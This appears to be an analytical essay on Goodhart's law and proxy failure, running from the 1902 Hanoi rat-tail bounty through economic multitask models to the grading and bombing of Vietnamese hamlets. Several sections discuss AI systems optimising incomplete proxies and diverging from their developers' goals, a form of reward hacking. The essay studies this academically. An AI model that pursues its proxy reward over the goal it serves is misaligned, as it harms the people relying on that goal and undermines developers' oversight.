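# When the pursuit of "peace" or "safety" defeats its purpose: Goodhart's law and proxy failure in policy

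## What does it mean for a policy to defeat its own goal?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name comes from monetary policy, but the same thing happens wherever people want something that is hard to observe, such as a healthy city or the end of a war, and reward something easier to observe instead. Often the resulting policy is only disappointing. In the worst cases it defeats its own goal, meaning that the effort spent on the substitute leaves the goal further away than if nobody had tried. Goodhart's law alone does not explain these cases.

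In 1902, French officials in colonial Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would reach the city from southern China. Researchers had recently traced the spread of the disease to rat fleas, and brown rats had settled in the sewers that the French had built a few years earlier. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), the city first paid rat catchers for every corpse. When the corpses became a nuisance, it paid for tails instead and offered all residents one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Before long, tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for their tails.

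In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the historian Michael Vann describes to Franceschini about a hundred identical forms, dated April to July 1902, that he found by chance in the archives. The first forms list a few hundred dead rats a day. The figures soon rise, often to between 7,000 and 14,000 a day and once to more than 20,000, then fall to dozens and, on the last page, to zero. Anyone who had only the forms up to the peak would have concluded that the city was winning. After three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed, and that smugglers were bringing in more rodents from all over Tonkin, the northern region around Hanoi.

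The end of the story is less certain. John and colleagues, citing Vann's research, write that the rat population surged when the programme stopped because people freed the now worthless animals. But in the short version Vann gave Franceschini, people release rats while the bounty is still running. A mass release after cancellation is also the standard ending of a similar story about cobras in colonial Delhi, which a guest on the radio programme Freakonomics qualified with "apparently". Both kinds of release may have happened in Hanoi. The forms count only dead rats, so they cannot show how large any surge was.

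### Goal, proxy, regulator and agent

John and colleagues use the bounty to introduce four terms. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by influencing others through some form of feedback. In Hanoi this was the colonial government, which paid the bounty. The *goal* is the state the regulator tries to bring about, here a smaller rat population. The *agents* are whoever or whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the people bringing in tails. The *proxy* is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, here the number of tails. Nobody in the system has to be aware of these roles. A population of peahens choosing mates by their plumage also counts as a regulator, with plumage as the proxy for the quality of the offspring.

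How these terms apply depends on the level being considered. A small rat population was a goal, but it was also a proxy for the absence of plague. Similarly, a regulator at one level can be an agent at the next, like a department head in a large company who manages staff and reports to executives.

Rewarding a goal directly can be impractical. In Hanoi, officials could not keep a running count of living rats. Even with one, they could not have told which residents had earned the money, and everyone would have had a reason to leave the hunting to the neighbours. More generally, John and colleagues argue that no regulator can foresee every way agents will respond to a reward. They add that regulators who want to choose consistently between options have to rank them, which encourages them to use a single number even when the goal has many sides.

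People usually call what the residents did "gaming". John and colleagues put the word in scare quotes because agents can simply be responding rationally to their incentives. The bounty failed the regulator but worked rather well for the residents, and in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

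### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these links between money and incomes had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists his paper as the first to refer to what became known as "Goodhart's Law". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control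 purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account carried by a blog on central banking, Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on evaluating social programmes, contains what people now call Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to damage the social processes it was meant to track. In one of Campbell's examples, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. In another, police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to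 other unsolved burglaries. The researcher who studied this practice believed that some of the confessions were false. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) points out that Strathern drew on a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin when she restated the law in this general form. Her example was the 2:1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects a 2:1, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

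Goodhart and Strathern both wrote about a loss of information, in which observers can no longer learn from a number what they once could. Campbell went further and described damage to the schooling or policing that the number is meant to measure. But even Campbell's law does not imply that pupils learn less, or that more burglars go free, than if nobody had set the target. Supporting that claim requires examining what agents do when they pursue a proxy.

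### How the proxy and the goal come apart

John and colleagues call it *proxy failure* when a proxy diverges from its goal, and they expect pressure towards it whenever two conditions hold. First, feedback on the proxy must have consequences for the agents. Higher stakes increase the pressure, but nobody has to intend to cheat, because selection can also cause proxy failure. If a school system keeps promoting the head teachers with the best test results, those whose habits happen to favour tests will end up running the schools, even if none of them tried to raise scores.

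The other condition is complexity, meaning that several causal routes lead to the proxy and some of them at least partly bypass the goal. Once a reward is on offer, agents look for the easiest way to produce the proxy, and nothing ensures that this route runs through the goal. A caged rat, for example, is presumably easier to catch than one in a sewer. John and colleagues think that the more routes there are, the less likely the easiest one is to run through the goal. They support this with theoretical arguments and say that it still needs rigorous testing.

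They draw a small causal diagram that sorts an agent's possible actions by their effects. Some actions serve only the goal. Poisoning a nest deep in a sewer, where nobody could retrieve the bodies, would have reduced the number of rats but earned nothing. Other actions serve both the goal and the proxy, such as killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail. Others raise only the proxy, such as handing in the tail of a rat killed in a distant village.

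The regulator pays for tails, the proxy, hoping to get more sewer rats killed. But a tail from the village earns the same cent. As residents learn this, they shift their effort towards work that produces only tails, possibly at the expense of useful work the bounty never paid for, like the poisoning.

Rat farming does not fit this diagram, because it raised the tail count while also working against the goal. John and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, saying that for Hanoi one would have to add an inhibitory arrow from the proxy to the goal, since breeding rats not only diverted resources but did direct harm. The extra arrow distinguishes a policy that works against its own purpose from one that only wastes effort.

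None of this makes failure certain. Some proxies stay informative even as they inflate, as when every school raises its grades but the better pupils still get the highest ones. Biologists also assume that some animal signals cannot be faked, because the displayed trait depends directly on the quality it indicates. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some noise.

### Three outcomes

"Proxy failure" therefore covers results that vary widely in severity. In the mildest case, the proxy stops being informative. Strathern's students may be learning as much as before, or more, but an employer can't tell them apart by their degrees.

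A worse result is that effort shifts away from the goal. Campbell describes an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. When it judged them by the number of people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The staff did not directly harm any jobseeker, but they spent their time raising the numbers instead of giving useful help.

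In the worst case, the actions that raise the proxy also damage the goal. This happened when residents released farmed rats to breed. It also happened with the burglars' bargains, if the goal is justice, because each extra confession improved the police statistics and shortened a guilty man's sentence.

A policy defeats its own goal when it leaves that goal further from being met than if the regulator had never adopted the policy. Comparing the result with the previous year can't establish this, because Hanoi's rats might have multiplied anyway, and neither can comparing it with what officials hoped for. By this standard, an uninformative proxy is not self-defeating in itself, although it wastes money and may mislead the regulator into bad decisions later.

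Diverting effort toward a target defeats the goal when the losses in what is neglected outweigh the gains elsewhere. Suppose the employment office wants as many people in work as possible, and its target leads to fifty more placements among the easy cases and ten fewer among the hard ones. That may be unfair, but forty more people have jobs. If the target instead leads to ten more easy placements and fifty fewer hard ones, the office has defeated its own goal, even though no one on the staff did anything harmful.

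A policy can defeat its own goal without causing neglect elsewhere if the actions that raise the proxy do the damage themselves. Each farmed rat that someone released moved Hanoi further from its goal, and a higher bounty would have encouraged more farms. Honest kills still reduced the number of rats, so the policy as a whole could in principle have come out ahead. The uncertainty about how the episode ended matters because farmed rats added to the infestation only if someone released them. Vann's account is good evidence that people did release rats, and so that the bounty encouraged acts that worked against its purpose. Hanoi may plausibly have ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty, but the dead-rat tallies are not enough to prove it.

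### Numbers and words

A *measured proxy* is a proxy in the form of a number, such as a count of tails, a test score, or the body count by which the American military assessed its units in Vietnam. But a regulator can also reward a word. Suppose a minister presents a surveillance bill as a public safety measure, and legislators who have doubts about its contents vote for it because they want to be on the side of safety. The minister gets their votes whether or not the bill makes anyone safer. In this case the legislators are the regulator, the minister is the agent, and the word "safety" is a *verbal proxy*, which is a word or claim by which an audience decides whether to approve an action.

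This stretches the framework somewhat. John and colleagues say that a proxy can typically be expressed as a magnitude. A word has no magnitude, though the approval it brings can be counted in votes. John and colleagues do list votes and popularity as a proxy for good governance, and they think that insincere election promises clearly fit the pattern, though they know of no earlier work that explicitly applies it to democratic elections. A government can therefore be both a regulator of the people it pays and an agent of the people who elect it.

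### What does not count

Plenty of policies disappoint or do harm without defeating themselves in this sense, and Hanoi in 1902 supplies material for telling them apart.

If the officials had only wanted to look busy, thousands of tails a day would have served that purpose. A critic could then have accused them of lying about their goal, but not of defeating it, because they would not have been pursuing the goal they announced.

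Forecasting errors don't count either. The French justified their new sewers as a defence against disease, and Vann credits the building programme with helping against cholera, but the sewers also gave rats an ideal home. This happened because the planners failed to foresee a side effect, not because they pursued a proxy. Such a mistake can do as much harm as a bad target, but the remedy is better knowledge of sewers and rats. The bounty also involved poor foresight, but there the reward itself led people to farm rats, which could have happened even if officials had predicted the rats' behaviour perfectly.

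A government may also accept a trade-off knowingly. The authorities in Hanoi eventually concluded that quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing corpses did more against plague than the bounty had. These measures angered the population. If the officials knew they would and went ahead, they gave up some public goodwill for some protection from plague. One may find that trade outrageous, but it sacrificed something separate from the goal of stopping the plague, and that goal was better served.

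A policy can move between these categories while it runs. An official who starts paying for rat tails without foreseeing that people will farm rats is making an honest mistake. If he sees the tailless rats and keeps paying because the tally looks good, he has begun to care about the tally for its own sake, and is close to the official who only wanted to look busy. Goodhart noticed the same temptation among monetary authorities, who may tolerate manipulation they have detected so that they can claim a "success".

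## When does pursuing a proxy lower the goal itself?

Most proxies are imperfect, but many policies that rely on them still do some good. A hospital that hires surgeons by their exam marks won't get the best surgeons available, but it will probably get better ones than by drawing lots. Pursuing an imperfect proxy lowers the goal itself only under further conditions, and researchers in AI, philosophy and economics have each identified some of them.

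### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that break the link between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples are brief and mostly hypothetical.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Any inexact score is partly luck, so a regulator who selects for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose an education ministry uses one year's test results to choose its best schools to advise the weaker ones. Some of the chosen schools are excellent, some had an unusually good year, and most are a bit of both, so the ministry should expect them to be less good than their scores suggest.

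How much less depends on the amount of noise. Put the average school at 0, and let each score be the school's true quality plus noise, where both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. Then:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise) = score / 2

A school that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and a school that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. As the ministry becomes more selective, the shortfall grows from 2 to 3, but the expected quality also rises. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the growing shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, a score of 4 would predict a quality of only 1, which is still better than average.

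The exact halving depends on these assumptions, but a weaker conclusion holds whenever the noise is independent of quality. A better school is then at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given cut-off, so the schools that clear it are, on average, at least as good as schools in general. Independent noise can make the tests a waste of money, but it can't make the ministry's choice worse, on average, than a random one. That can happen only if the proxy's error is related to the goal.

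One such connection appears in *extremal* failure, where the regulator pushes the proxy to extreme values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose a health ministry studies hospitals that keep patients for five to ten days after an operation, and finds that patients do better where stays are shorter, because those hospitals are better organised. It then gives its contracts to the hospitals with the shortest stays, including some that send people home after one day. Those patients may be leaving before they are fit to go, and the ministry could end up with worse care than if it had ignored length of stay. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this problem. The regulator may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or a different process may take over outside that range. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger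 than they were built for, so the relationship between measured speed and damage changes at the top of the scale.

In *causal* failure, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests where pupils who do well on one usually do well on the other. A teacher then trains the class in general test-taking skills. This changes one of the traits that made the two sets of results agree, so each test will probably become a worse predictor of the other. The pupils need not be worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant claim only that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones, and that pushing further on the measure can become counterproductive. A teacher who alters the marks makes them useless as evidence without changing what the pupils have learned.

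*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. Sometimes an agent exploits a measure that the regulator already uses. In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect", after the supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India, and Hanoi's rat farms fit that description. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a better-documented case, in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide basic skills test to improve her own performance rating.

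These mechanisms often occur together, and any of them except pure noise can lower the goal, though none has to. Once a proxy stops tracking the goal, whether the goal stagnates or declines depends on what agents give up to raise the proxy.

### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when optimising an incomplete proxy is counterproductive. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics is not specific to computers.

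In their model, the state of the world is a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better if everything else stays the same. Each feature has a minimum level. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. An agent changes the world step by step, within the available resources, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

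Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles in a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing feature is still above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly, which frees some resources without lowering the proxy. The agent can then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This raises the proxy, so the process has not yet settled.

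The agent gives no weight to the features missing from the proxy, so even without hostility towards them, it will accept any loss in them for the smallest gain in the proxy.

One of the paper's examples is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality. The site starts with a random or chronological ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of features as the proxy, and total value eventually fell below its starting level in each case.

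The theorem also covers proxies that nobody values for their own sake. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof requires the proxy to increase with each feature it counts, but doesn't require true value to increase with those features. A regulator may care only about feature *x* but reward feature *y* because the two have usually gone together. If *x* and *y* compete for the same resources, an agent determined to maximize *y* will drive *x* to its minimum. This would explain why some correlations disappear once people start to rely on them.

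Still, a feature at its minimum is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example with two features, where the limit on resources is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true value is *x* + 2*y*. If the proxy is *y* and neither feature can go below zero, the agent puts all five units into *y*. True value is then 10, the highest possible, because each unit of *y* adds twice as much value as the unit of *x* it replaces.

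### The same proxy from two starting points

Neth also gives an example in which pursuing the proxy can do harm. Suppose only happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, matter, and true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. Each additional unit of either feature takes twice the resources of the one before, so putting everything into one of them is wasteful. The best option is equal amounts, about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64.

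Now suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so an agent maximises happiness alone. It ends up with no beauty. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 2^*x* = 19, so happiness is about 4.25, which is also the total value.

Whether the policy defeats its goal depends on where the world started. With the same proxy, agent and final state, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

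Neth's argument needs only the starting and final states, but filling in a route between them is instructive. Assume the agent leaves beauty alone until resources run out, and after that gives up only as much of it as it must. Starting from (3, 3), the world then passes through these states:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
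| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses idle resources, and everyone benefits. Then it starts giving up beauty to gain happiness, and each further gain takes more beauty than the last. The final quarter unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. Anyone who looked only at the happiness column would see steady progress. Neth notes that AI researchers have observed similar curves when training systems on a simplified reward.

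The route from (2, 2) includes the same decline. Happiness can rise to 4 before beauty has to fall, which raises true value to 6. True value then drops to 4.25. The world ends up slightly better than it started, even though the policy continues far too long.

Neth defines a separate measure of loss for each comparison. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best achievable state and the one the proxy leads to, here about 2.40. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the final one, which is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2). If the world would otherwise have stayed as it was, a policy defeats its own goal when its actual proxy loss is positive. Ideal proxy loss is the most it would be worth giving up to learn how to measure and maximise true value instead of the proxy.

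### Which conditions guarantee harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which pursuing an incomplete proxy must eventually do damage. They settled on one that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources be closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world changes too much in any direction, the result is either unachievable or worse than the chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

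If Compactness holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that a feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only if Compactness does.

The first of Neth's two objections concerns the proviso about how far a feature can fall. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, but pursuing the proxy from (2, 2) does no harm, because beauty reaches its floor at zero before much damage is done. If the floor were at −1, the agent would keep going, and true value would end at about 3.3, below the initial 4. The theorem therefore shows how bad things would get if features could fall a long way, but not whether they can. An anonymous reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, read the result similarly, as showing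 roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of states is arbitrarily bad.

The other objection is that Compactness excludes reasonable ways of valuing things, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad the world can be. If no state can have a value below zero, then every feasible state is at least as good as zero. This includes states in which some feature has dropped without limit, because the definition of Compactness ignores the lower limits on features, so the set of such states is unbounded. Neth illustrates the problem by taking the happiness example and passing true value through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking and the agent still ends up in the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness can therefore hardly be what makes the proxy harmful, since it depends on how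 one labels the scale.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Since an agent that maximises the proxy drives all the missing features to their minimum, it can't reach any of these states. Neth argues for the condition informally by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would give something to at least one of the parties absent from the negotiation.

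Minimal Balance guarantees only that the result falls short of the ideal. It holds in the happiness example whatever the starting point, so it doesn't distinguish cases where the proxy helped from cases where it hurt. Neth's stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, does. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave the world worse than it was. In the happiness example, the best achievable value with no beauty is about 4.25. This is worse than (3, 3), so Actual Balance holds from that starting point, but it is better than (2, 2), so the condition fails from there.

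Actual Balance is also easier to apply than Compactness because it requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, rather than a numerical scale. This is an advantage for a goal like peace, since people may agree that one situation is worse than another without knowing by how much.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well rounded. He gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may benefit from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. He also mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody built it.

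The condition assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It comes close to assuming that a world without the neglected feature would be worse than the present one, and the theorem then shows that the agent will bring that world about. I don't think this makes the condition empty, because it clarifies that critics who accuse a policy of defeating its goal should be able to name what the proxy leaves out and argue that losing all of it would outweigh everything the policy could gain. That is easy to argue when a proxy for good research leaves out the significance of the work, and much harder when it leaves out only the formatting of the footnotes.

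All of these results concern where the process ends, not how long it takes. A proxy and its goal might rise together for decades before they diverge, and a government might drop the policy long before then. Neth quotes Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxies fail. The model also mostly leaves out uncertainty, and it has a single agent with full control over the world, so nobody reacts to the policy and no outside event affects it. Real agencies often lack the power to drive anything to its minimum, which may protect people from the worst results.

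Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that when developers optimise general-purpose AI systems very hard, the plausible default is that the proxy and the developers' goal start to move in opposite directions, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The happiness example gives some support to the second claim, since the proxy column alone doesn't show the row where true value begins to fall. The first claim is more speculative. It rests on an argument that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow, and it doesn't establish how much optimisation pressure any particular policy applies.

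### Paying for one task among several

Economists had already studied what happens when the agent is a person who responds to pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why employers tie wages to measured output far less often than standard theory predicted. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

One example is the controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. They argued that a fixed salary would be better than rewarding only the part of teaching that tests can measure.

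In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and effort has a personal cost. The employer sees a noisy measure of some of the work and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit. The agent chooses the efforts that give the best balance of pay, cost and risk, and the employer sets the rate with this response in mind. Suppose that basic skills (task 1) are measurable and higher-order thinking (task 2) is not, and that teachers do some of both. The best rate of pay for measured results is then:

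rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes how hard extra effort on the other is, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

Noise and risk appear only in the denominator, where they make the best rate smaller without changing its sign. The sign depends on the numerator, so the same bonus can help one school system and harm another. If drilling basic skills makes it harder to teach thinking as well, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer has to subtract the value of the thinking that pupils lose from B₁. When that loss exceeds B₁, even a very small reward for test results lowers the total benefit, although the basic skills are worth having. If the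 two tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the case for rewarding test scores is stronger than basic skills alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous, careful and helpful. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to those unmeasured qualities, and that the builder can shift attention freely between them and speed. They also assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under a fixed fee, the builder will divide that work however the homeowner asks. If there is any bonus for punctuality, the builder will put all their attention into speed, and the job becomes worthless. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

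This result depends on extreme assumptions. If some careless work still had value, or if attention were harder to shift, a small bonus might be worthwhile. The more general finding is that an employer should weaken the reward for one task when competing tasks are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives on sales or profit. In their view, the company withholds such incentives to keep managers from neglecting the long-term value of the business. The pattern fits the model, but it could have other causes.

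### When the reward pays for harm

A reward can go wrong in ways other than neglect. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by their risk and distortion. *Risk* arises when a measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control. *Distortion* arises when the measure encourages a different mix of actions from the one that would serve the goal. Distortion can make a reward harmful even when there is no risk, as a simple calculation shows.

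In a hypothetical bounty scheme, a city pays residents b per rat tail. Residents can hunt rats in the sewers or farm them, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of hunting and farming they do. Each unit of either activity produces one tail. The total cost of their effort, in the same units as b, is (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each activity gets harder the more of it they do. An extra unit of hunting costs them a₁ and earns b, so they hunt until a₁ = b. Likewise, they farm until a₂ = b.

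Suppose each hunted tail means one rat fewer, while each farmed tail leaves two more rats in the city because some farmed rats escape and breed. The reduction in rats is then a₁ − 2a₂ = b − 2b = −b. A bounty of 1 leaves the city with one more rat than before, and a bounty of 3 leaves it with three more. Any positive bounty increases the number of rats, and a larger bounty increases it further, while the number of tails, 2b, also rises.

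Now suppose each farmed tail leaves only half an additional rat. The reduction becomes a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0.5b, so the bounty reduces the number of rats despite the farms, and a higher bounty reduces it further. But the residents' total effort is b². If one fewer rat is worth one unit of effort, the net gain is 0.5b − b², which peaks at 0.0625 when b = 0.25 and falls to zero at b = 0.5. Beyond that point the policy is wasteful, because the effort exceeds the benefit, but it isn't self-defeating, because the city still has fewer rats than it would without the bounty.

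The bounty does more harm than good once each farmed tail leaves more than one additional rat. If farming took half as much effort as hunting, residents would farm twice as much, and half a rat per farmed tail would cancel out the hunting. Whether the real bounty in Hanoi did more harm than good would depend on how many rats escaped from the farms and how much easier farming was than hunting in the sewers.

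The harmful version of the bounty, in which each farmed tail leaves two extra rats, does damage from the first cent, so a smaller bounty only does less harm. In the happiness example, by contrast, a moderate push on happiness from (3, 3) improved the world, and stopping early would have preserved the gain. The proxy rises from the start under both policies, so the regulator can't use it to tell them apart. Economists have since applied a version of the multitask model to the Colombian army, whose soldiers also had more than one way to produce what their commanders counted.

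## What happened when armies measured progress towards peace?

Decades before Colombia's commanders began to reward kills, the American military in South Vietnam tried to manage a guerrilla war using statistics. The United States wanted a stable, non-communist state that could survive after American troops went home. Its opponents, communist insurgents called the Viet Cong, often lived in the villages where they fought, so the military could not tell who was winning from the movement of a front line. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought in analysts from the research organisation RAND and set up data systems to track the war. Among many other measures, the military rated the security of almost every hamlet and counted the enemy dead.

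### A grade for every hamlet

In 1967 American district advisers began grading hamlets from A (most secure) to E, based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969 advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and the rest quarterly, and a computer turned the answers into a grade.

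Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed the calculation in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*. The designers had sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, the computer first treated all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update the probabilities after each answer. The updates relied on a table of how often each answer was expected for hamlets of each grade.

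In an invented example, an adviser reports no guerrilla sightings in a hamlet. The table gives the probability of that answer as 90 per cent for an A hamlet, 70 per cent for a B, 50 per cent for a C, 30 per cent for a D and 10 per cent for an E. If the five grades were equally likely before the report, their probabilities are now 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. With 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, the hamlet's expected score is 3.8.

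The computer rounded this to the nearest whole number, here 4, or a B. It then merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade, which was all that military planners saw. When it merged two scores, it took their average and rounded down. If there had been only two topics, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.49 would have received a B, because its scores rounded to 5 and 4, while a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 would have received an A, because both of its scores rounded to 5.

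Many details of the scoring were arbitrary. For one topic, the designers asked military officers how likely each answer was in each kind of hamlet. The replies varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. Even so, Dell and Querubin found that large changes in the score went along with real changes in security.

### Bombing on either side of a cut-off

Comparing bombed hamlets with others doesn't show whether bombing made them safer, because planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. Bombing would then look harmful even if it worked. The rounding of grades makes a fairer comparison possible. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and planners who scheduled strikes in advance considered the hamlet's grade along with other factors. American or allied fire struck hamlets that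 had barely earned an A in about 5 per cent of months, and hamlets that had barely missed one in about 10 per cent. Since hardly anything else separated these hamlets, the extra bombing was close to random.

Dell and Querubin compared about 12,000 hamlets with scores just above or below a cut-off, using the first time each hamlet's score came that close. A score just below the cut-off raised the share of months with strikes near inhabited areas in the following quarter by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28 per cent. In essence, they estimated the effect of the bombing itself by dividing the later difference in security between the two groups by the difference in bombing.

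This comparison works only if the grade affected hamlets solely through air strikes. The best check comes from 1969, when the system was a pilot and the computer produced grades that nobody sent to the planners. That year, falling just below a cut-off had no detectable effect on bombing. Dell and Querubin also found that the Viet Cong had attacked hamlets just above and just below the cut-offs about equally since 1964, and that the grade made no difference to where ground troops operated in the next quarter.

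Over the rest of the American war, the average hamlet had strikes near its inhabited areas in about one month in four. The table compares that level of bombing with no bombing.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
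| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The estimates are imprecise. For the guerrilla squad, the margin of error runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic organisations narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. They are persuasive because so many point the same way. Armed forces records also show American troops operating more often near the bombed hamlets, and Vietnamese interviewers heard more complaints about poor security from people living just below the cut-offs. Both support the reports of Viet Cong activity, which advisers could have exaggerated to justify more bombing.

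The guerrilla squad is the most informative outcome because its members were part-time fighters from the village itself. If bombing had merely drawn insurgents in from elsewhere, the local squads would not have grown. Neighbouring villages also did not become noticeably safer, as they might have if insurgents had left them for the bombed villages.

Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, so the answers to the next quarter's questions about it were worse and its grade was more likely to fall. The lower grade then led to more bombing. A single score just below a rounding cut-off raised the share of months with strikes by an average of 4.4 percentage points from the next quarter until the American withdrawal.

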